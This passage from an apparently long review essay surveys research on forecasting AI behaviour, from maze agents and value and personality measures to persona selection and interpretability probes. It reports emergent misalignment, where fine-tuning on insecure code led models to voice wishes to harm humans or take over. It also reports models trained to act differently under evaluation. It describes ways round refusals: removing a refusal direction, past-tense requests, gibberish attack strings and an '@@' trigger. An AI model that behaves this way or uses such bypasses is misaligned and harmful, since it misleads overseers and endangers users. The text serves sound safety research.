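Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers (the 55 entries of *S*, τ and a starting value for **w**) and used the same 57 for all 298 agents. They compared the predicted chances of reaching one object, the other or neither with what the agents had done. The table gives the average loss, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 is perfect), on training histories not used in the fitting. The last two columns are the harder tests because the held-out histories were of a different kind from those used in the fitting.

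| Method | Random quarter held out | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method did best in every column. Using only the last stage was much worse, so an agent's earlier training matters for predicting its choices. Ignoring the order of the stages made predictions only slightly worse, except when the method had to predict two-stage training from one-stage examples. Part of the remaining loss comes from summarising an agent by scores, since even scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices gave a loss of 0.092, compared with the method's 0.151 on the full dataset. Using only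 the training history, the method achieved nearly four-fifths of the reduction in loss that the fitted scores achieved over assuming equal chances.

The method correctly predicted the direction of 87.71% of choices, or 79.03% after excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object. The second figure is probably the one to compare with the earlier 89.73%, which also concerned only the two objects. Both of the method's figures are for agents used in the fitting, but the loss was barely higher for held-out histories.

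Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so they didn't directly measure how much chance affects the goal an agent learns. Their method makes one prediction for each training history. If two agents with the same history can end up with different goals, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, the method must be wrong about at least one of them. Brown and Young reply that many of their training histories are nearly the same, with only the colours or shapes swapped, which serves a similar purpose to repeating the training. These near copies help establish the average pattern, but they don't show how far an individual agent may depart from it.

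### Four assumptions about larger models

The maze study is the worked example for a research agenda that its two authors call Developmental Cognitive Interpretability. They want to predict how an AI system will behave in new situations by modelling how its goals, beliefs and motivations develop during training. They list four assumptions, each more specific than the one before:

1. The behaviour of AI systems in new situations has some structure, even if people cannot easily interpret it.
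2. A few interpretable quantities, such as the scores in the maze study, can capture that structure.
3. Information about the training is enough to predict how those quantities change, without observing the trained model.
4. Researchers can learn both links, from training to the quantities and from the quantities to behaviour, by studying similar systems, and what they learn will hold for new kinds of training and new situations.

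They think there is already good evidence for the first two assumptions in language models. They say these models have identifiable values and that scores of the same kind describe their choices fairly well, though they acknowledge that some behaviour depends heavily on context and on accidental correlations in the training data. They say nobody has directly demonstrated the third or fourth assumption for language models, and they offer indirect support, such as the fact that developers can predict from the amount of training how well a model will predict text.

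An overseer most needs the assumptions that have not been demonstrated. If only the first two hold, someone has to observe each new model making many choices before predicting any others, and repeat this after every round of training. If the third and fourth also hold, a developer could compare training plans before running any of them. The two researchers say their main uncertainty is scaling up to language models. They are starting with simple training of a model's character and hope eventually to make informal theories precise enough to test. One of these is the persona selection model, which treats a language model as simulating a character.

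### What toy settings cannot show

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the candidate rules in advance. Li and colleagues could look for heads that track violations because they had written the nesting rule. Even so, 18 of their models followed a shortcut that was neither candidate rule. Nobody can list the rules that fit a language model's training data, so researchers don't know which patterns to look for or which test would tell the rules apart.

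The forecasts also relied on having many similar networks. Li and colleagues needed a population of models to discover that hierarchical heads are associated with nesting, and Brown and Young fitted their 57 numbers on 298 agents. A developer cannot train hundreds of copies of its largest model. It could study small models instead, but it would have to show that the results apply to the large one. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in larger networks. They also expect larger networks to vary less by chance, which would make forecasting easier.

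The new situations in these experiments were only slightly new. Brown and Young's agents stayed in the same kind of maze, with the same moves, and chose between objects made from a short list of colours and shapes. The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Brown and Young point out that other goals may not split into parts this way, and it isn't obvious what the parts would be for a goal such as keeping a customer's data private.

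Studies of small networks provide even less evidence about rare failures. A model that counts brackets is wrong about every string in Li and colleagues' new set, so a few trials are enough to reveal the failure. The maze agents also had no reason to behave differently during tests, whereas a language model with evaluation awareness might.

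## Experiments on language models from the outside: traits, values and personas

Brown and Young could summarise a maze agent's goals with 24 scores because the agent had only 24 objects to choose between. A language model has to respond to almost anything, and nobody knows in advance which few quantities would summarise its behaviour. Researchers have mostly borrowed candidates from the study of people, taking preferences from economics, and values and personality traits from psychology. They measure each quantity by asking the model quick questions, then check how well the answers predict what the model does in another setting (the measure's predictive validity).

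### Preferences among 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the models would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". The order of the options can affect the answer, so they asked each question several times in each order and recorded how often the model chose each state.

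For each model they then fitted two numbers per outcome. One, μ, is how much the model values the outcome on average, and the other, σ, is how much that value varies from one occasion to the next. The predicted chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. This is close to the formula for the maze agents, with an allowance for how settled each preference is. If the two averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both σs are 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome 80% of the time. If both σs are 1.5, it should do so only 61% of the time.

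The fit uses 1,000 numbers to cover 124,750 possible pairs, so it is a short description in Dennett's sense if it predicts well. It predicted comparisons left out of the fitting, and was more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had more consistent preferences. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%.

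Mazeika and colleagues also tested the scores on other kinds of questions. Some involved gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the scores measure how much a model values things, its score for a gamble should equal the average of its scores for the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Larger models came closer to this, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with an election. Other questions were open-ended, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. That is much better than guessing if there were many options, but a forecaster relying on the scores would still have been wrong fairly often.

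However, no model actually had to save a painting. The forecasts used one kind of written answer to predict another, and a model's actions could differ greatly from its answers. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to choices about numbers of lives and calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the same model may deny this preference if asked outright. If it does, one of the two kinds of answer must be a poor guide to how it would allocate medicines, and asking more questions of either kind would not show which.

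### Stated values and chosen actions

Asking a model what it would do in a situation described in detail gets somewhat closer to how it would actually behave. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, gave 3,000 dilemmas to more than 20 models. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking its test results, but exposing the fraud would halt trials that are helping dying patients. A model that chooses to report the fraud puts truthfulness ahead of protecting the patients. The study counts each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action over those behind the other, and uses these results to rate 16 values, much as chess players are rated from their games.

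They also asked GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. The stated rankings correlated with the rankings from the dilemmas at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, so using them to predict the models' choices would have been slightly worse than ignoring them. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth of 16 values when asked, but their choices in the dilemmas ranked it first. The rankings from the dilemmas were also more consistent. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's scored 0.76 across five contexts, such as healthcare and education, while its stated rankings scored only 0.55 across five wordings of the same question. For GPT-4o the figures were 0.69 and 0.63.

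The more demanding test used HarmBench, a public evaluation in which automated attackers try to get models to help with things like computer crime and biological weapons. The dilemmas don't cover such topics. Chiu and colleagues compared 28 models' value ratings with their published HarmBench scores and found correlations for six of the 16 values. Models that ranked privacy, truthfulness or respect highly tended to be safer (correlations of 0.40 to 0.51), while models that ranked sustainability, learning or care highly tended to be less safe (−0.48 to −0.55).

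Fewer than one of the 16 values would be expected to pass the usual significance threshold by chance, so at least some of the correlations are probably real. The finding is also worth knowing because few people would have guessed that a caring model is easier to misuse. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in ranks unexplained, and several of the 28 models are related models from the same developer, so they count for fewer than 28 independent cases. The correlations also might not predict how a new model will behave, because its developer may have changed the training in a way that breaks the link.

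Chiu and colleagues report much stronger associations within the dilemmas. When a chosen action expressed truthfulness, for example, it was 78% less likely to involve seeking power, and when it expressed care, it was about twice as likely to violate someone's privacy. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, labelled each action with both its values and its risks, and it is very unlikely to label the same action as both truthful and deceptive. Funder criticized very narrow descriptions of people for the same near-circularity.

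The rankings also had an if-then structure, changing with whom the value concerned. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when the value concerned people than when it concerned other AI systems, while communication ranked 6.3 places lower. An overseer about to deploy a model among other AI agents would miss this if they saw only a single ranking. Allowing a model more reasoning made little difference to its ranking, and models of different sizes from the same family usually ranked the values alike, though the Llama 4 and Gemma 3 families were exceptions. If this pattern holds, a developer could learn something about a large model's values from a smaller one in the same family.

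### Personality questionnaires

Personality questionnaires are even easier to administer than dilemmas, and researchers have given many of them to language models. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers predict behavior. They gave 12 models questionnaires on self-control and the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), then gave them tasks adapted from psychology. One was a card game in which turning over more cards meant taking more risk. In a test of sycophancy, a model answered a moral question, then was given the question again with a user's contrary opinion attached, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

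Post-training made the models' self-descriptions more stable and more like a coherent human personality. Yet only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. That is well above the 5% expected by chance, so the questionnaires probably measured something relevant to behavior. But just 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance, although the largest Qwen model reached 82%. A forecaster who assumed that an agreeable model behaves like an agreeable person would have got the direction wrong about half the time. Telling a model to be agreeable sharply raised its agreeableness score but barely changed its sycophancy.

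One possible explanation is that the questionnaires were too vague. Even in people, as the studies of traits showed, a broad trait predicts a single act weakly. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore replaced the Big Five with questions about a specific behaviour in a specific setting. For example, they asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was cautious. In people, such stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The researchers tested 11 models under 54 conditions each, varying the temperature, the random seed, the instructions given before the conversation and the policy that the questions described, such as avoiding losses or pursuing gains.

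When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across three tasks. Including a fourth task, on implicit bias, lowered the average to 0.25. Big Five scores still did not predict behaviour. The researchers then moved the task to a new conversation, where the model could not see its earlier answers. The table gives the correlation between answers and behaviour in each arrangement, and its last column gives the correlation between the model's behaviour in the two arrangements.

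| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour in one against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving way to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared. The models' questionnaire answers stayed fairly similar across conversations, but their behaviour did not. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it, so the questionnaire had caused the behaviour it seemed to predict. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link in separate conversations. Overseers nearly always have to predict behaviour in a separate conversation, because the customer's conversation won't include the questionnaire.

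The result for implicit bias is odd but more useful. In this task, the model matches names from different social groups with good and bad words. The firmer a model's self-reported intention to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its matches were. A stable negative correlation predicts behavior as well as a positive one, provided that someone has measured it instead of assuming the self-report is accurate.

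Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 different characters to play, on the theory that a definite identity might keep their behaviour consistent with their self-descriptions. The characters made the self-descriptions more consistent from one conversation to the next. But they did not restore the link between self-description and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it, and for honesty they weakened the link from 0.53 to 0.38.

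All of these correlations compare a model with itself under slightly different settings, so a low correlation does not show that the model is unpredictable. A model that never gave way to any user would be perfectly predictable, but its questionnaire answers could not correlate with its behaviour because its behaviour would not vary. The results are therefore evidence against using questionnaires to detect shifts within a model. Each model may still have a steady level of sycophancy, which an overseer could measure by giving it many chances to be sycophantic.

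### Why ability may be easier to forecast than conduct

Forecasts of what models can do look better than forecasts of what they will choose to do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces scales for how much a question demands, for example in reasoning or specialist knowledge. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a later paper that uses the scheme, the rubrics for these scales refine seven broad categories of ability into 11 cognitive dimensions. An annotator applies the rubrics to questions from existing public tests, which puts very different tests on the same scales. Running a model on the questions then shows how its success falls as each demand rises, which gives its level of ability on each scale.

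To predict whether a model will succeed at an unfamiliar task, one rates the task's demands and compares them with the model's ability levels. Suppose a model answers nearly every question that needs reasoning up to level 3 and hardly any above level 4. It should then be able to answer a legal question that needs level 2 reasoning, even if nobody has tested it on law, as long as the question doesn't require more legal knowledge than the model has. Zhou and colleagues report that a predictor using the demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess predicts success well, even on tasks and tests unlike those used to build it.

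This probably works in part because difficulty has an order. Someone who can solve hard equations can nearly always solve easy ones. Conduct has no such order. A model that lies to spare a user's feelings may still refuse to lie about a large fraud, and may even report it. An annotator can also rate how much reasoning a question needs without knowing anything about the model that will answer it. But how strongly a situation pushes a model to lie depends on what that model responds to, which is what the overseer is trying to find out.

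Training also pushes ability in one direction, since the developer wants correct answers everywhere. But the tendencies it instils in conduct can conflict, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and the forecaster has to know which will prevail. The psychiatrists who predicted the results of Milgram's obedience experiment got this wrong. Wrong answers are also common enough in tests to show where a model's ability runs out, whereas the misconduct that most worries an overseer may not occur in testing at all.

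Ability can also be hard to predict. Models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, which no scale of difficulty would predict. A model could also do badly on purpose. But a measured ability still sets some limit on what a model will do, because a model that cannot write a working computer virus will not release one, whatever its values are.

### Emergent misalignment

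The studies described so far tried to forecast the behaviour of a finished model. An overseer also needs to know what further training will do. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, and one would expect it to change behaviour mainly in cases similar to those examples.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples in which a user asks for help with a simple piece of code and the answer contains a security flaw the user never requested. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the trained models expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, although these desires have no apparent connection to writing insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Most of the models' answers remain harmless, but malicious answers become more frequent in conversations that have nothing to do with code.

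Other narrow training has had similarly broad effects. Models fine-tuned to give wrong answers to medical questions also behaved harmfully outside medicine. Models fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds began to respond as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states.

More than one rule fits the training examples, as with the mouse that learned to go to the corner. Both "write insecure code" and "behave like someone who would sabotage a user" fit here. Nobody can list all such rules for a language model, but Marks and colleagues propose where to look for them.

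### What sort of character would say this?

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic give the name "persona selection model" to an idea that, they say, others had discussed since at least 2022. On their account, a network learns to simulate a very large range of characters, or personas, during pre-training, because predicting how a story, a speech or an argument on a web forum will continue requires keeping track of what the people in it want, believe and are like. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. On this view, one should be wary of ascribing beliefs and goals to the network, but it is as sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant as to a character in a novel.

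For forecasting the effects of training, it comes down to a procedure:

1. Take a training example, consisting of a prompt *x* and an answer *y*.
2. Ask what sort of character would give the answer *y* to the prompt *x*.
3. Expect training on the example to make the Assistant more like that character, in other situations as well.

One way to make this exact is to treat each example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If P(*c*) is the probability that the Assistant is character *c* before training, Bayes' rule gives

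P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*c*) × P(*y* | *x*, *c*)

Here ∝ means multiplying the two terms for each character and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The table uses invented figures to show the calculation for a single example of insecure code that the user did not ask for.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of adding the flaw unasked | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious programmer | 98% | 0.1% | 23% |
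| Careless programmer | 1.5% | 5% | 18% |
| Saboteur | 0.5% | 50% | 59% |

Saboteurs are rare, but they add flaws so much more often than other authors that a single flaw makes a saboteur the most likely author. Saboteurs presumably also have unpleasant views about people, so the flaw makes such views more likely too.

Now suppose the prompt asks for insecure code, perhaps because the user is teaching a class on security, and all three characters would comply, say, 90% of the time. Multiplying every row by the same number and rescaling leaves the table unchanged, so the procedure predicts that this training will not change the Assistant's character. According to Marks and colleagues, when researchers train on the same insecure code but change the prompts to request it, the model indeed does not become broadly misaligned. In 2025, two groups (Wichers and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues)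 developed this into a technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers reword training prompts so that an unwanted answer becomes acceptable. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praise for actual bullying would teach the child to bully.

The arithmetic should not be taken too literally. A second example would raise the probability of the saboteur to 97%, and a few more would make it practically certain, yet models fine-tuned on a whole set of such code still give mostly harmless answers. Marks and colleagues themselves think it somewhat too strong, given the evidence, to say that fine-tuning is nothing but this kind of updating. The procedure predicts the direction in which a model's behavior will change but not how often the new behavior will appear, and a developer deciding whether to release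 a model needs to know if it will turn malicious in one conversation in five or one in five million.

Evidence about the Assistant can also come from descriptions of how it behaves. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents that described it as adding a certain kind of annotation to its code only when someone is evaluating it. The model then did this when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. This is slightly alarming for an overseer, because a false description of a model in its training text can become true.

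### Explanations after the fact

Marks and colleagues published their account in February 2026, when emergent misalignment, inoculation prompting and the Pangolin experiment were already known. They use the account to explain results that had surprised people, so these results don't test whether it can predict new ones. Emergent misalignment had also helped persuade people of the persona view, so it isn't an independent test of that view.

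Critics argue that if the models trained on insecure code had stayed friendly, that result would have been just as easy to explain. The explanation would have been that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who are badly trained or in a hurry, so a model that learns to write it should become sloppy but stay kind. The reply is that the answers in the training examples put a flaw into a few lines of code for no evident reason, which a malicious programmer does more often than a careless one. The persona view also requires only that malice become more common than before, even if it stays rare.

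If we raise the careless programmer's share in the invented figures from 1.5% to 30%, at the expense of the conscientious programmer's, then after one example the saboteur's share is 14% and the careless programmer's is 82%. The main prediction is now sloppiness, as the critics say, but the saboteur's share has still risen from 0.5%, as the defenders say. The change in assumptions affects the size of the increase but not its direction. Since nobody knows the true shares, someone who had heard only about the training data could have defended a wide range of forecasts, including an increase too small to notice.

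Inoculation prompting seems to me better evidence for the persona procedure than emergent misalignment, because it compares training on the same bad code with and without a prompt that asks for it. A rival explanation might be that any training on bad code damages the effects of earlier safety training, but that would predict the same damage in both cases. The persona procedure correctly predicts a difference.

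Marks and colleagues also make predictions that can be checked in advance. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions secret. The developer could train it to say that it has no knowledge of any instructions, or that it can't reveal them. Both would keep the secret, but the first answer is a lie, so they predict that training the model to give it should make the model more willing to lie about other things. Similarly, they expect that training a model to deny having emotions could backfire if the resulting character has emotions and hides them. Some evidence already supports their advice to add more stories about admirable AI systems to the training text. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of malign AI behaviour to the pre-training data made the finished assistant more malign, while adding descriptions of benign behaviour made it more benign.

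In a proper test, people would apply the procedure to a few dozen sets of training data and write down the probability of each broad change before any models were trained on them. Their forecasts would have to be more accurate than simply assuming that a model changes only in the setting it was trained on. They should also be more accurate than forecasts from people who have never heard of personas, because anyone could guess without a theory that a model trained to do bad things may do other bad things.

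### How much of the behaviour belongs to the character

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character determines, and they list behaviour that seems to count against their account. An overseer who understood the character could still be surprised by any behaviour it doesn't determine.

Language models make some mistakes that people would not. A model that handles university mathematics may miscount the letter R in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the sum was 8, said the equation was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Attackers can also use automatic search to find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, although no character has an evident reason to be swayed by them. Marks and colleagues attribute these behaviours to faults in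 the model's simulation of a character. Similarly, a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who says so, but the error comes from the novelist's beliefs rather than the chemist's character.

This defence is reasonable, but if every inhuman action counts as bad acting, almost nothing can refute the account, and it doesn't help an overseer predict when the acting will fail. An attacker's string of gibberish creates the kind of dangerous situation that an overseer would want to find, but thinking about the Assistant's personality will not reveal it.

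The experiments with questionnaires raise a different difficulty. If behaviour follows character, telling a model to be an agreeable person should make it give way more often, but Han and colleagues found almost no effect. A defender could say that the Assistant was playing a part and kept its own habits, as actors do. That may be right, but it would mean that a persona installed by a prompt and one installed by training differ a good deal in depth, and the procedure as stated gives no way to tell how deep a given change will go.

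There is also evidence that training changes more than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the Assistant's task. Heads means a pleasant probability puzzle, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message from the point where the user reports the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and the bias also appeared with other pairs of tasks. Before post-training, the same model gave each result about half the time. The model was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's, so either the Assistant's preferences affected how the model simulated the user, or those preferences were never confined to the Assistant.

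Marks and colleagues describe a range of views that fit such findings. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, the network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask, which it could take off in a situation sufficiently unlike its training. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. As an example, they imagine a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a character who knows about them and lies, or it might switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who sincerely denies knowing. Both would give the same answers. In the second case, an overseer who asked only whether the Assistant is honest would judge the character correctly but mispredict the system's behavior.

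It is also uncertain whether the account will hold for future models. Behaviour is expected to be persona-like because post-training teaches little that is new, and because adapting an existing character is an easy way for a network to meet the developer's demands. Both reasons weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, which rewards completing tasks rather than resembling anyone. Marks and colleagues say the account did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when such training grew a great deal, but they describe this as an intuition and offer no measurements. Some of their critics expect a slower change, in which the Assistant still controls the model's behaviour but drifts until it no longer resembles any character in the training text. Asking what sort of person would behave this way would then become steadily less informative, and someone using this method could not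 tell from the method itself that this was happening.

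## Experiments that look inside language models: neurons, directions and larger structures

A model's character could drift while its answers to familiar questions stay the same, and researchers hope to detect such a change by studying the model's activations. The best-known activation study of a safety behaviour is about refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024) averaged a chat model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a single direction. Removing this direction from the activations made the model comply with requests it normally refuses, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

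Few findings about language models have better causal support. But an overseer can't tell from the direction alone which untried requests will get past the refusals, because the activation along it depends on everything the earlier layers do with the words of the request. Even someone who knew the direction exactly could not have predicted from it that requests in the past tense would often succeed. They would have had to run the model on such a request, and then they could have read the answer without measuring the activation.

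A correct finding about a network's insides can help people control or monitor a model without helping them forecast what it will do. Forecasting requires that a pattern found on familiar inputs also hold on new ones.

### Predicting which answers will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on five tasks. One task, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price falls between two amounts, such as whether $9 is between $5 and $12. A model can solve it by checking whether the price is above the lower amount and whether it is below the upper one, and earlier researchers had located activations that seem to encode these two facts. The other four tasks involved sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink,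 factual questions, multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP).

Huang and colleagues then changed the prompts without changing the correct answers, for example by writing prices in lira instead of dollars or adding typos. They deliberately picked changes that made the model less accurate. Switching to lira lowered its accuracy from 96% to 91%, and rewording the Mary and John sentences lowered it from 98% to 71%. The forecaster had to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

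The usual way to predict whether a model's answer is right is to use its confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to that answer. Another common way is to train a probe on the activations at the prompt's last token, using examples of right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, uses the swap test from the theory of causal abstraction. They take the activations that should encode, say, "above the lower amount" from the new prompt and copy them into runs on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the output changes as the high-level rule requires in 18 of 20 runs, the score is 0.9. A high score suggests that the model computed that fact correctly on the new prompt, so its answer is probably right.

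The table covers three of the ten changes. Each figure is the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, as with the forecasts about bracket rules. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Task and prompts | Confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, familiar | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| PriceTag, in lira | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| MMLU, familiar | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
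| MMLU, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, familiar | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. An overseer choosing a method for PriceTag by its results on familiar prompts would have picked the probe, which lost most of its accuracy when the currency changed. On the reworded Mary and John sentences, the probe fell from 0.82 to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues found that many activations correlate with correctness on familiar inputs, but that only a few still do on changed inputs, and these are mostly the activations that affect the answer.

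The method also needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when failures are rare, but it requires someone to have worked out the rule the model follows. MMLU mixes subjects such as law and algebra, and the only known rule that covers them all is roughly that the model picks one of the options. On familiar MMLU questions, the causal methods did no better than confidence. Causal influence alone also isn't enough to predict correctness. Some activations in early layers strongly affect the output but predict correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

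Counterfactual simulation is closer to an early warning than to a forecast made before release, because the model must process the new prompt and then be run many more times. The test sets were also half right answers and half wrong ones, which makes any warning look more reliable than it would be if wrong answers were rarer. Suppose a warning goes off for 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. On a balanced set, 80% of its alarms are correct. That falls to 28% if 9% of answers are wrong, as with prices in lira, and to about one in 2,500 if one answer in 10,000 is wrong.

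### A mechanism for counting characters

Researchers have also used an account of a network's internals to find an input that makes the model fail, which is the second of the overseer's tasks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model cannot see the page, so it has to count the characters in each line. If lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42, a space and "tin" bring it to 46, which fits. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the line has to break before the word.

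Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so together they indicate the current position in the line. Six directions captured 95% of the differences between the average activations for different counts. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations in these directions with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction of where the line would break.

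The model counts using certain attention heads that attend from the end of one line to the end of the previous line. Gurnee and colleagues checked what else these heads attend to in a wider range of text and found the string "@@", which programmers' tools place before a list of changes to a file. They inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminum without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to the marker, and the model no longer predicted a line break, to which it had previously given a probability of 0.79. The marker also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

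As a control, they inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break remained the most likely continuation. A few badly disrupted the line-break prediction, and nearly all of these are common in code. The pairs that most diverted the counting heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction most.

This is a real prediction about a new input, and the control shows that "@@" was an unusually good choice. But other pairs in the control also worked, and finding them required no theory. A computer could try all of the roughly 9,000 pairs of ordinary keyboard characters. Knowing the mechanism should matter more for longer triggers, since there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ strings of ten characters.

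Gurnee and colleagues chose a task that the model does very well because they expected its mechanism to be unusually tidy. Their first attempts with probes and swaps still failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for. A probe fitted to a single direction explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, but the network represents the count on a curve through several directions. Their account doesn't explain how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, but it is still more detailed than any account of how a model decides whether to lie.

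### Probes and features that stop working

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that such interventions are often unreliable. Tan and colleagues found that the effect of steering varies widely between inputs, and that steering sometimes fails or does something unintended. A developer who tests a steering direction on a few dozen prompts therefore cannot assume it will work on the next one.

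The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its training data. Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model with different kinds of text, and a refusal feature learned from chats did not carry over to web text. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that the features also depend on the random seed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take this as a limit on using the features to stand in for the whole model. If two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations learn different features, neither set can be the complete inventory that enumerative safety would require.

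Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that probes built on sparse autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over probes built on raw activations under several difficult conditions, including a change in the kind of input. Such an advantage on new data might have made the features useful for prediction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in the same year that probes built on a few such features were worse than ordinary probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

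Lee and colleagues use an imaginary translation system to explain one source of the trouble. The English phrase "the doctor" can be masculine or feminine in Spanish, and the system always chooses the masculine. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active for all of them might respond to doctors, in which case the system has a bias, or to men, in which case it might be translating correctly. As with the mouse and the cheese, data like the training data can't show which, so someone has to check whether the neuron is active for a sentence about a woman doctor.

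These methods still have some uses. Gurnee and colleagues doubt that they could have understood the counting mechanism without sparse features, which led them to quantities they had not thought of. But the features alone were confusing, and dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on text wrapped to known widths. Lee and colleagues also describe Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders for code, whose developers improved a model's performance on one kind of text pattern by strengthening the matching features. Probes remain useful as monitors because they take almost no compute to run, and better training examples have made them considerably better at detecting made-up facts. Features are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses and a probe can be a reasonable alarm, but there is no reason to trust either on unfamiliar inputs until someone has tested it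 on them.

### Forecasting what training will do to a trait

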